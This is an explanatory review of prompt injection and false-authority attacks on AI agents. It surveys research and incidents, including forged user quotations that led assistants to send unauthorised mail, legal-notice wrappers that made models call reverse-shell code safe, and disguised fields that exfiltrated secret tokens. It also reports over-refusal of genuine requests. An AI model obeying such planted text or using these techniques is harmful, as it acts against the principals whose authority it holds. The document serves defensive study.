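# Prompt injection and false authority in AI agents: what technical defences can and cannot guarantee

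## How an AI agent receives instructions, and what prompt injection is

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, which are software functions that send email, search files, run code or move money. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and within a delegation, which is what the principal has permitted it to do. Much of the text an agent reads is written by people other than its principal or developer, such as suppliers, job applicants, opposing lawyers and the owners of web pages, and some of them want the agent to serve their interests instead of the principal's.

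Prompt injection is text that makes a model act on the wishes of someone not entitled to direct it. In September 2022, Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with OpenAI's GPT-3 model, showed that GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the passage to be translated contained a contrary instruction. A day later, the software developer Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security flaw and proposed the term. The main risk then was mostly embarrassing output, but the risks grew once developers gave models tools.

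### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and agents in general follow the same basic cycle. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. The model then generates more tokens, one at a time, to produce either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a function and supplies its arguments. If the output is a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

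The prompt usually grows during a conversation. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. A web page that the agent fetched at step 3 is therefore still in the input at step 30, when the model chooses whether to send an email. When the text approaches the model's size limit, Codex replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, this was a summary written by the model, and a summary may not distinguish what the user typed from what a document contained.

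### Role tags

Role tags divide the stream by marking whether each stretch of text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. OpenAI (2025) documented the tags that its gpt-oss models use. When instructions conflict, the five roles rank, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Each message consists of an opening token, the role name, a second special token, the content and a closing token. The three special tokens have their own entries in the vocabulary; the opening token is number 200006.

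In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model answers, its input is a single string. The string begins with a system message giving the model's identity and the date, and a developer message that sets a friendly tone and lists the weather tools. Next come the user's question, a line of the model's reasoning, the tool call, and the tool's output, which says it is sunny and 20 degrees. The string ends with the opening of a new assistant message, which the model then completes.

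The tags are meant to indicate how much authority a message has, as well as to structure the conversation. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a model should incorporate tool output but never obey it. How reliably models follow this rule has to be measured, but even a model that always followed it would depend on the application to label text correctly. OpenAI (2024) specified that the application always sets a message's role, and described the user role partly as a catch-all for data that developers want to supply. Codex inserts messages under the user tag that no user typed, such as a description of the current folder. A tag therefore records which channel the software assigned to a text, not who wrote it.

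### A purchasing assistant and two contracts

In a hypothetical case, a company gives an assistant three tools, for reading mail, sending mail and approving payments. An employee asks it to summarise a contract that a supplier has sent. The request covers reading and summarising the contract, but not replying to the supplier or paying anyone, although the assistant has the tools to do both.

The assistant calls the mail-reading tool, the software appends the contract under the tool tag, and the model runs again. The contract might contain a sentence telling the assistant to approve the supplier's invoice. If the model then calls the payment tool, the supplier has caused the company to pay by putting an instruction in the contract.

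Now suppose the supplier sends a different version that contains no order, only a statement that its confirmation has already been approved. This is a claim, meaning that it asserts a fact which, if true, would make a further step proper, such as mailing the confirmation back or releasing a payment. A good summary would mention the statement, since it is part of the contract. The model goes wrong if it assumes the statement is true and acts on it. The wording gives little reason for suspicion, because ordinary business correspondence often mentions approvals, and this statement might even be true. The model cannot tell from the contract alone. Either way, the task is still to write a summary, which requires neither of the other two tools.

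In January 2026 Willison reported a real case close to the command version. Superhuman, an AI mail product, had leaked a user's correspondence after being asked to summarise recent mail. An injection in one incoming message caused the assistant to submit content from dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google form. The assistant didn't need a mail-sending tool, because the product allowed its output to load images from a Google address, and a request to that address could carry data into the form. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

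### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write an agent's choice of action as a function. With simpler letters than theirs, it is:

*T* = *A*(*S*, *U*, *H*, *C*)

Here *A* is the agent, *S* the system prompt, *U* the user's request, *H* the record of earlier tool calls and results, and *C* the text retrieved from outside. The result *T* is either nothing or a tool call, which consists of a function and its arguments. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and adds text to *U* to override the limits set in *S*. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker's text is in *C*. Both supplier contracts are examples of indirect injection. Although the formula lists four separate inputs, the model receives them as a single sequence with tags in it.

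Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion tools. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In the indirect form, an attacker could plant text on a page that a search would retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or hide it in an image. The researchers also warned that an assistant able to read and send email could spread an injection from one user to the next, like a computer worm. By July 2026 Håkon Måløy had built something similar for Microsoft Word. Willison recounts that hidden instructions in a source document could lead Microsoft's Copilot assistant to copy them into the document it was drafting, which could then spread them further.

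Jailbreaking means trying to get past the safety rules built into a model, for instance to obtain instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean this. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Usage still varies. The US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its 2024 taxonomy, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if its text impersonates a more privileged role.

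The distinction matters for defence because a model that refuses every request for a drug recipe may still approve the supplier's invoice. Approving invoices is harmless in itself and a normal part of the model's job, so the approval is wrong only because of who asked for it.

Some definitions of prompt injection do not clearly cover attacks that contain no command. In August 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which the agent unpacked an archive and ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. A reader objected that the model had never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed that this was not classic prompt injection. A wider definition, based on an attack's effect, would include the supplier's false statement of approval if it makes the assistant pay, because the model has then acted on the wishes of someone with no right to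 direct it, even though the statement is not phrased as a command.

Prompt injection can also change what an assistant says to its user without causing an unauthorised tool call. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a seller write only the text attached to its own product, with no access to the user's data. The text gave the assistant generic directions to keep the product in view, tie it to the user's needs and offer help with adopting it. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users chose the product more often in all 18 combinations of environment and user model, and the average gains in the three environments ranged from 34 to 77 percentage points. The buyers were models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. The seller's permission to publish a product description did not give it authority over the buyer's assistant.

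### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, one of the best-understood flaws in web security. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a prewritten command. A visitor who types a quotation mark into a name field can close the text early and add their own command, such as one that deletes the table of users. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value and never as part of the command.

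In 2022 Willison hoped language models could use the same remedy, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately and was still open to injection through the data. By April 2023 Willison thought the remedy was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, observed in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles instructions and data differently, while a language model processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token. Role tags look a little like placeholders, and they do offer some protection because the provider controls them. In a properly built application, the supplier cannot write a genuine user tag into a contract. But the model receives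 the tag as more input. It has learned from examples what usually follows a tag, whereas a database's parser enforces the boundary between instructions and data in code. The contract's sentences pass through the same computation as the employee's request.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This conclusion is about the model and does not settle what a designer can achieve by restricting the system around it, for example by keeping untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions. But it is a reason not to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query soon. Even with parameterised queries available, by David C's account, SQL injection attacks did not peak until around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described.

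### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into misusing privileges that they lack themselves. The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 memoir, *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

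No single step was faulty. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler acted with both the customer's authority and its own, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for forbidden names would not have helped for long, since the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it.

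The purchasing assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the company's power to pay while processing a stranger's text, and the payment system checks only whether the assistant may approve payments. But the assistant is harder to secure. The compiler accepted a file name in one known place, so its programmers could at least look for every place where it wrote a file. An agent takes in free text, and any sentence might affect any later action. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

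### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with a defence in place. Many defences include a guard, which is a separate model or rule set that inspects text for prompt injection. A guard's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the defence.

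Attack success rates and task completion rates mean little on their own. Ying and colleagues ran 629 indirect injection cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office work. Against an undefended agent, six attack styles succeeded between 2% and 4% of the time and a seventh succeeded 45% of the time, so an evaluation without the seventh would have made the agent look nearly safe. One guard cut the success rate of every style to below 4%. But it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 85% to 40%, which suggests that it was blocking a lot of harmless work.

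Attack success rates change most when attackers adapt their attacks to the defence. In November 2025, Willison's *Prompt injection* summarised a study in which Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Against spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text as data, fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time and automated adaptive attacks succeeded 99% of the time.

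Newer agents do much better on fixed tests. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation in which none of 720 indirect injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews each action before it runs. If the attempts were independent and typical of what attackers send, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about forty of every ten thousand malicious emails would succeed.

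## What counts as authority for an agent, and how it is faked

"Authority" can mean at least three things that matter to an agent. The first is the right to direct the agent, which belongs to its principal and anyone the principal has put in charge of it. The second is credibility about facts, which a source has when there is good reason to believe it on a given subject. The third is legal power to bind the principal by creating or changing the principal's obligations, as a director does by signing a contract.

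The supplier in the purchasing example has some credibility and may have some legal power. It knows its own stock and delivery dates better than anyone at the company, so the assistant can reasonably report what the supplier says about them. And if the company has signed an agreement that lets the supplier raise prices on 30 days' notice, a notice from the supplier changes what the company owes. But the supplier has no right to direct the assistant. The assistant should tell the employee about the higher price, and the company can decide whether to pay it, dispute it or look elsewhere. The employee, by contrast, may have every right to ask for a summary but no power to commit the company to anything.

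A source can also have authority over one part of an action but not another. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, give the example of a user who asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The agent's input also includes a directory entry for Alice, an outdated address from the agent's memory and an untrusted note naming other recipients. The user's request determines that the agent should send an email, and the directory determines the address, even though a directory can't give orders. The note should determine neither the action nor the address.

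Liao and colleagues built 450 tasks along these lines and tested several open-weight models, changing only whether a statement was labelled trusted or untrusted. They measured how strongly each model favoured the correct action, on a log-odds scale. A statement pointing to a different action lowered this score by 2.08 when labelled trusted and by 1.10 when labelled untrusted. So the models discounted untrusted sources by about half, when they should have ignored them. Switching the label changed the models' final action in only 5.4% of these cases.

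### Forged identity, forged approval and false statements

An attacker with no authority over an agent can pose as someone who has it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed a Discord display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent detected the switch in the existing channel but accepted the impostor as its owner in a new private one. Display names are weak evidence of who is typing because users can edit their own.

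In a forged approval, the sender may use their real name but invent someone else's permission. The supplier might write under its own name that the company's finance director has approved its invoice. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested a blunt version of this on teams of agents, some set up for legal work. They added a phrase to each harmful request attributing it to an administrator or similar figure. In the worst-affected arrangement, where agents passed tasks among themselves, the attacks succeeded 82% of the time on average across ten models that are now old. The rate does not show how much the false attribution added, since agents in the same study often obeyed harmful requests without it.

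The third possibility is a false statement by a correctly identified author. Suppose the company has told its assistant to pay for goods once they arrive, and the supplier writes that it delivered them on Tuesday. If it did not deliver them and the assistant pays, the supplier has obtained the payment by lying about a fact, without impersonating anyone or falsely claiming permission.

A forged approval or a false statement doesn't need to contain a command, because the principal has already given one. The company has told the assistant to pay once a condition is met, such as delivery or approval by finance, and the supplier only has to make the assistant believe that it has been met. The assistant then pays on the company's instruction, so even an agent that never obeyed an outsider could make this mistake.

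Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, compared the two kinds of lie, invented facts and invented authority. They wrote 130 refund, insurance, university and banking requests, each missing one piece of evidence required by the written rules. A model had to approve or deny each request using a sheet of verified facts. The prompt also included a note from the customer, labelled as unverified. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, an invented fact that filled the gap raised wrongful approvals in all four model families, by 6 to 22 percentage points. A note from a fictitious supervisor who had "approved" the exception clearly raised wrongful approvals in only one of nine configurations, Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning turned on, from 9.5% to 42.1%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and reasoning turned off, the same note lowered them by about 7 points. Insults, threats and emotional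 appeals had almost no effect.

The timing of an invented fact also mattered. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 denied a customer's claim for a stand mixer and twelve plates, which came without proof of ownership. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, although none was, and the model approved the claim. It denied a new claim containing the same words. In seven configurations, a follow-up to a denial won approval 14 to 49 points more often than the same text in a new request. One explanation is that the models treated the later message as an update to the records. When Yao and colleagues added a line stating that staff had rechecked the records and found no change, most of the follow-up's advantage disappeared, except with Seed.

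Some models resist these lies. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable model in the comparison, approved none of the requests it should have denied. But the reviewing models had no tools and could not ask to see the receipt, so the test is weak evidence of how an agent that can investigate would behave.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, originally a theory of privacy, offers a way to describe all these cases. Under the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A family doctor may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer would usually be a violation. The diagnosis is the same in both cases, so its content cannot explain the difference.

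The theory describes each norm with five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition that permits the flow, such as consent, a legal duty or a professional role. When a new practice breaks an existing norm, Nissenbaum asks whether the norm is worth defending, given the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting.

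*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the theory from disclosing information to taking actions. It treats an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The table applies this version to the supplier's contract, assuming the assistant is deciding whether to email a confirmation.

| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the purchasing example |
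|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The supplier |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The supplier |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company |
| Information type | What is the action or disclosure? | A confirmation that might commit the company |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | The employee's request, which covers only a summary |

A forged identity gives the agent a false value for the sender, and a forged approval gives it a false transmission principle. An agent can also identify all five parameters correctly and still misjudge whether an action is legitimate. For example, a sender might write that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If that is true, the user could want a quick reply, but the sender may have invented it as an attack.

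### Emails that differ by one clause

To test false claims of permission, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause said that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, citing a source such as a company policy or a manager. In the neutral version, it said only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Both versions mentioned the assistant, so that the word alone would not reveal the attack, and neither used stock phrases about ignoring instructions.

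The researchers first ran all 8,400 emails through two of Meta's guards, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a guard gives a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect guard scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it tended to rate the neutral emails as slightly more suspicious than the attacks, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. These results are less surprising given that Meta trained the guards to recognise typical injection wording, which these emails lacked. A guard trained on emails like these might separate the two versions, but it still could not tell from an email whether a claimed approval was real.

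The next test gave the emails to an assistant that could send mail. The assistant should have sent an email when users asked it to handle replies, but not when they asked only for a summary or something similar. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of it with extra training against prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| What the user authorised, and which email arrived | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B |
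|---|---|---|
| Reading only, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reading only, false claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies, false claim of authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, the model trained against injection, did much worse when the user had authorised only reading, but false claims of authority explain little of this. They added about four points to Llama's rate and three to SecAlign's, and both models sent a lot of unauthorised mail even without them. The system prompt probably encouraged this, because it instructed the assistant to send mail directly whenever appropriate, without drafting a reply or asking first. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign may have been trained for a simpler situation, in which outside text should never lead to an action, and that this training clashed with a prompt permitting some actions.

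They also tried both models on 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public contest. Neither model sent any mail. When the models were told to flag suspicious content in their summaries, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%, so SecAlign resisted the attacks without warning its user about nearly half of them.

### Letting the attacker revise

The unrevised emails barely worked on a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in only about one of 150 randomly sampled scenarios (0.67%) where the user had not authorised any replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 write the attacks, with access to the assistant's system prompt. Whenever an email failed, a judge model scored it and explained what the assistant had objected to, and the attacker tried again. Each scenario allowed three independent runs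 of up to 15 emails, and a single unauthorised message from the assistant counted as a success. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and in 61.4% of cases the attacker's first email was enough.

The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it beneath the attacker's own. One user, Michelle, had asked for a summary of emails about staff training. The attacker's original email said that a colleague had authorised her assistant to send acknowledgements, and the assistant warned Michelle that it had no such instruction from her. The attacker then forged a message in which Michelle said that her assistant handled routine acknowledgements. This time the assistant offered to send one, but waited for her answer. A vaguer forgery was less effective, because the assistant noticed that a formal audit record was not a routine matter. The third forged message specifically mentioned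 training confirmations, and the attacker added that other departments had already replied. The assistant sent the confirmation and reminded Michelle of what she had supposedly written.

Some successful attacks dated the forged message later than a restriction the user had set, so it looked as if the user had changed their mind. The invented receipt was similar, in that a later message seemed to override the record.

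The attacker got the idea of forging quotations from its instructions, which strongly recommended the method on the grounds that the assistant would trust the user's quoted words over a sender's account of them. So the 96.7% applies to a well-informed attacker with up to 45 attempts, facing an assistant that had orders not to ask before acting. Most real attackers would know less about their target, and somebody might notice the failed attempts. But an attacker could practise on one model and then attack another. The best emails from this test, reused unchanged, succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

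In a variant of the test that prohibited forgery, the attacker could argue only that replying was the right thing to do, for example because a delay would hurt the user. These attacks rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. In one run, a conference organiser included a ready-to-send confirmation in the eighth email and wrote that an assistant should simply handle this sort of thing. The assistant sent it, committing the user to moderate a panel. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not put much weight on the 79.0%, because the attacker sometimes broke the rules and invented a permission. This backfired in one run, where an assistant that had offered to reply became more guarded when the sender mentioned an arrangement the assistant had no record of.

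### Honest requests that go too far

In two further experiments, colleagues asked an assistant for more than the user had delegated, but did not deceive it. In the first, the user let the assistant handle one kind of request from one colleague without saying what the permission excluded. For example, a finance director might let the assistant fetch standard reports for a colleague, who later asks it to approve an expense. The assistant should check with the director before approving the expense. The experiment used 300 such scenarios, covering email, programming, project management and finance.

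When the excessive request came immediately after the permission, Sonnet 4.6 carried it out in 29.9% of scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2% and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. When the colleague first made one to ten ordinary requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they had not become reluctant to act in general. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had designed the scenarios to look for the opposite effect, in which a run of approved actions leads an assistant to stretch its permission. The ordinary requests seem to have given the models a better idea of what the user meant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who could shape those early exchanges might use them to make a permission look wider than it was.

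The second experiment put two requests in one email thread. In one scenario, a company's general counsel had allowed the assistant to log updates on legal matters. A paralegal asked it to update a patent file and to tell an outside lawyer that the company accepted the liability terms in a licensing agreement. The paralegal was genuine and had the right to request the file update, which the general counsel's permission covered. But accepting the terms could bind the company, and only the general counsel could approve that.

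Across 100 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message to the outsider 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and Sonnet 4.6 6%. The models still completed nearly all their authorised work. When the user also stated that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write, but users have to foresee the problem first.

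Language models wrote all the emails and conversations in these experiments except the contest entries, though the researchers checked the last two sets by hand. The paired emails and the revised attacks used only one type of assistant, with one tool, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often such attacks would succeed in a company's real correspondence. They are better evidence of which mistakes models make, particularly that a model can reject a sender's claim of permission but accept the same claim in a forged quotation from the user.

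### Is a false approval prompt injection or fraud?

One could object that a false approval is ordinary fraud. A clerk who pays a supplier because of a forged approval has been deceived rather than hacked, and companies have long dealt with this problem by phoning to check or requiring a second signature. Some definitions of prompt injection would exclude a supplier's false claim that finance has approved an invoice, because the claim is not an instruction. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) defines the attack as injecting an instruction into untrusted data, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) defines it as inserting malicious instructions into an otherwise benign prompt.

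Resisting fraud and resisting injected commands also appear to be separate abilities. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model impersonated people such as relatives and colleagues in conversations with agents that could make simulated payments and look up passwords. In the Chinese-language tasks, the impostor succeeded 18.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 35.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. Adding injected commands raised the rate to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 but lowered it to 15.6% for Opus 4.6, apparently because the commands alerted Opus 4.6 to deceptions it would otherwise have missed. GPT-5.4 did well against plain impersonation partly because it was cautious in general, and it also refused 45% of genuine requests. Each of the 11 standard models checked less than a third of the claims that needed checking.

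Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat false approvals as prompt injection because they think familiar injection attacks work the same way. Text that imitates a system message gives the agent a false sender, just as a forged approval gives it a false transmission principle. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument from access control, that injection is a way around authorisation, whatever its wording. In both accounts the attacker uses the user's power, as the customer used the power of Tymshare's compiler.

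Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a practical reason, using the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. A defence that searches for hidden instructions will miss the email if the approval is false, while one that stops outside text from influencing any action will block the refund even if the approval is genuine. They state this trade-off as a theorem for cases where the agent cannot tell the true claim from the false one.

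Their account fits some attacks better than others. They count an order to ignore previous instructions as a false authorisation, which stretches the term, because such an order need not imply that anyone gave permission. False approvals also differ in what an agent must know to resist them. If the supplier writes that the assistant may send confirmations, the assistant can ignore this without checking whether it is true, because only the company can give it more authority, and the company can tell it directly. But if the company has told the assistant to pay any invoice that finance has approved, and the supplier writes that finance has approved this one, the assistant needs to know whether that is true. Even if a designer decides in advance that suppliers never direct the assistant, someone still has to ask finance about the invoice.

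## Whether legal language has a special hold on models

People generally take the demands of contracts, licences and court orders seriously. If language models have picked up the same habit from human writing, an attacker could exploit it by wording a prompt injection as a legal notice. *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections*, a 2025 report from Pangea, which sells AI security software, described such an attack and named it LegalPwn. When a legal notice preceded the attacker's command, several models described malicious code as safe. Pangea argued that this happened because models tend to comply with legal disclaimers.

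There are two other possible explanations. Models might comply with anything that looks official, in which case a notice from the IT department would work just as well. Or the legal notice might have no authority for the model at all and merely disguise the command as an ordinary part of the file.

An experiment could separate the three by keeping the command and its position the same and changing only the text around it (the "wrapper" in the table).

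| Wrapper | If legal wording matters | If any authority matters | If disguise matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low success | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant filler as long as the legal notice | Low | Low | Low |
| Official notice without legal wording | Low | High | High only where such notices are normal |
| Legal notice | High | High | High only where such notices are normal |
| Routine technical text that cites no authority | Low | Low | High |

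Source code often begins with a licence, so legal notices are normal there, and a test that uses only source code cannot separate disguise from the other two. The experiment would also need several versions of each wrapper and many runs of each, because small changes in wording can make a large difference. No published study appears to include all five conditions, though several include some of them.

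### Pangea's tests

Pangea gave twelve models from seven companies code containing a reverse shell, which connects the computer running it to an attacker and gives the attacker remote control. A comment in the code contained instructions not to mention the malicious function and to call the code safe. In the control, the first of five test cases, these instructions appeared alone, and all twelve models flagged the code as malicious.

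In the second case, Pangea put the same command after each of six kinds of legal text: a copyright notice, a disclaimer, a confidentiality notice, terms of service, a licence and a compliance statement. Several models now called the code safe. TechTalks' *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety* (2025) names Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3 among them.

The third and fourth cases added system prompts. The ordinary prompt, which asked the model to summarise code and warn about vulnerabilities, had mixed results. Some models did worse with it, apparently because they focused on describing the rest of the code and left out the malicious function. The stronger prompt told the model to put the safety of the code above everything else, even if the user asked it not to. With that prompt, only one attack succeeded across the 72 pairings of model and notice.

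The last case used a more elaborate command that relied on jokes and a change of subject. GPT-4o followed it despite the strong system prompt. Two Claude models, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 resisted in all five cases, although Llama Guard is a safety classifier, not a general assistant.

Pangea also tried the attack on two programming tools. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, told the user that a malicious project was a harmless calculator, and GitHub Copilot also described the malicious file as a simple calculator. In another test, Gemini CLI recommended that the user approve a command that would have opened the reverse shell. This is more serious than misdescribing the code, because Gemini CLI could have run the command itself once the user agreed.

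These tests show that the notices affected some 2025 models, but not that legal wording was the reason. All six notices also ordered the model to hide something from the user and to carry out the steps that followed, while the control gave the command with no such introduction. A memo from an imaginary IT department containing the same two orders might have worked equally well, but Pangea tested no wrapper without legal wording.

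The results are also hard to quantify, because Pangea reported them as ticks in a table, and a tick could mean that an attack worked every time or once in twenty attempts. In the main tests the code was part of the user's message, whose instructions a model is normally supposed to follow, so the tests are weak evidence of how a model would treat the same notice in a web page or a tool's output. Pangea also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells a guard that it says caught every attempt.

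Nobody appears to have published a retest of the six notices on 2026 models. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) compared legal with plain wording and found that legal wording barely changed most guards' scores, but it tested whether guards flag an instruction, not whether agents obey it.

### Changing the wrapper around a command

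*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports the closest published test to the one in the table. An agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, worked through 20 tasks such as scheduling and handling files. One tool's output contained a command, for instance to send data to an outside address. The required action and its target stayed the same while the presentation changed. The command succeeded in 5 of the 20 tasks when it was presented as a plain note, in 12 when it had an official label, such as a system update or an administrator's override, and in 15 when it came with a statement that the agent had entered a new operating mode.

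If official labels made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 5 and 12 would arise about 5% of the time (p = 0.054). Rashidi compared each presentation only with the official one and found no significant differences. Comparing the new-mode version with the plain note gives a p-value of about 0.004, so presentation probably mattered for this model. But the new-mode version, which was the most successful, cited no authority, though the agent may have assumed that only someone in charge could change its mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the officially labelled commands, partly because it often finished a task without calling the tool that contained them.

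In another experiment, official-sounding text worked less often than a direct order. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested agents that had to summarise a web page while holding a secret token they were allowed to send only to one trusted address. The page contained text meant to make them send the token elsewhere. On Llama 3.1 8B, a direct order worked in 70% of trials, and a statement that a newer policy had replaced the agent's rules worked in 45%. A fake policy footer and a supposed IT audit never worked on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o.

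GPT-4o resisted all ten of the original attack types. Rahman and Kim then rewrote the page so that the token appeared to be a routine technical field that any properly formed message would include. Two of the rewritten versions succeeded in all 20 trials against GPT-4o. Instructing the agent to keep the token confidential made little difference. Across all the rewritten versions, the success rate was 32% with those instructions and 38% without, a difference within the variation between runs. GPT-4o seems to have treated the field as part of its task, a mistake close to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe.

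This is good evidence that disguise can work without any appeal to authority, but disguise is not reliable either. Five paraphrases of one of the two fully successful versions had success rates from 0% to 100%. Thirteen newly written disguises failed in all 130 trials. This variation also weakens the result for the policy footer, since Rahman and Kim tried only one wording and another might have succeeded.

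Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, compared authority with six other principles from the psychology of persuasion. They placed injections, each using one principle, on copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's link or button. The authority version posed as an administrator's policy notice and described accepting its terms as a legal requirement, so it combined official and legal wording.

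Of 948 successful attacks on six models, 130 used authority. Each principle had 540 runs, so authority succeeded about 24% of the time, slightly below the overall rate of 25%. Social proof, the suggestion that other people have already done the same thing, succeeded 32% of the time. Authority succeeded more often than any other principle against two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. TRAP did not test a bare request to click, without any persuasion principle, so its results cannot show how much the policy notice added. They do suggest that an official notice with a legal threat was no more effective overall than other kinds of persuasion on these 2025 models.

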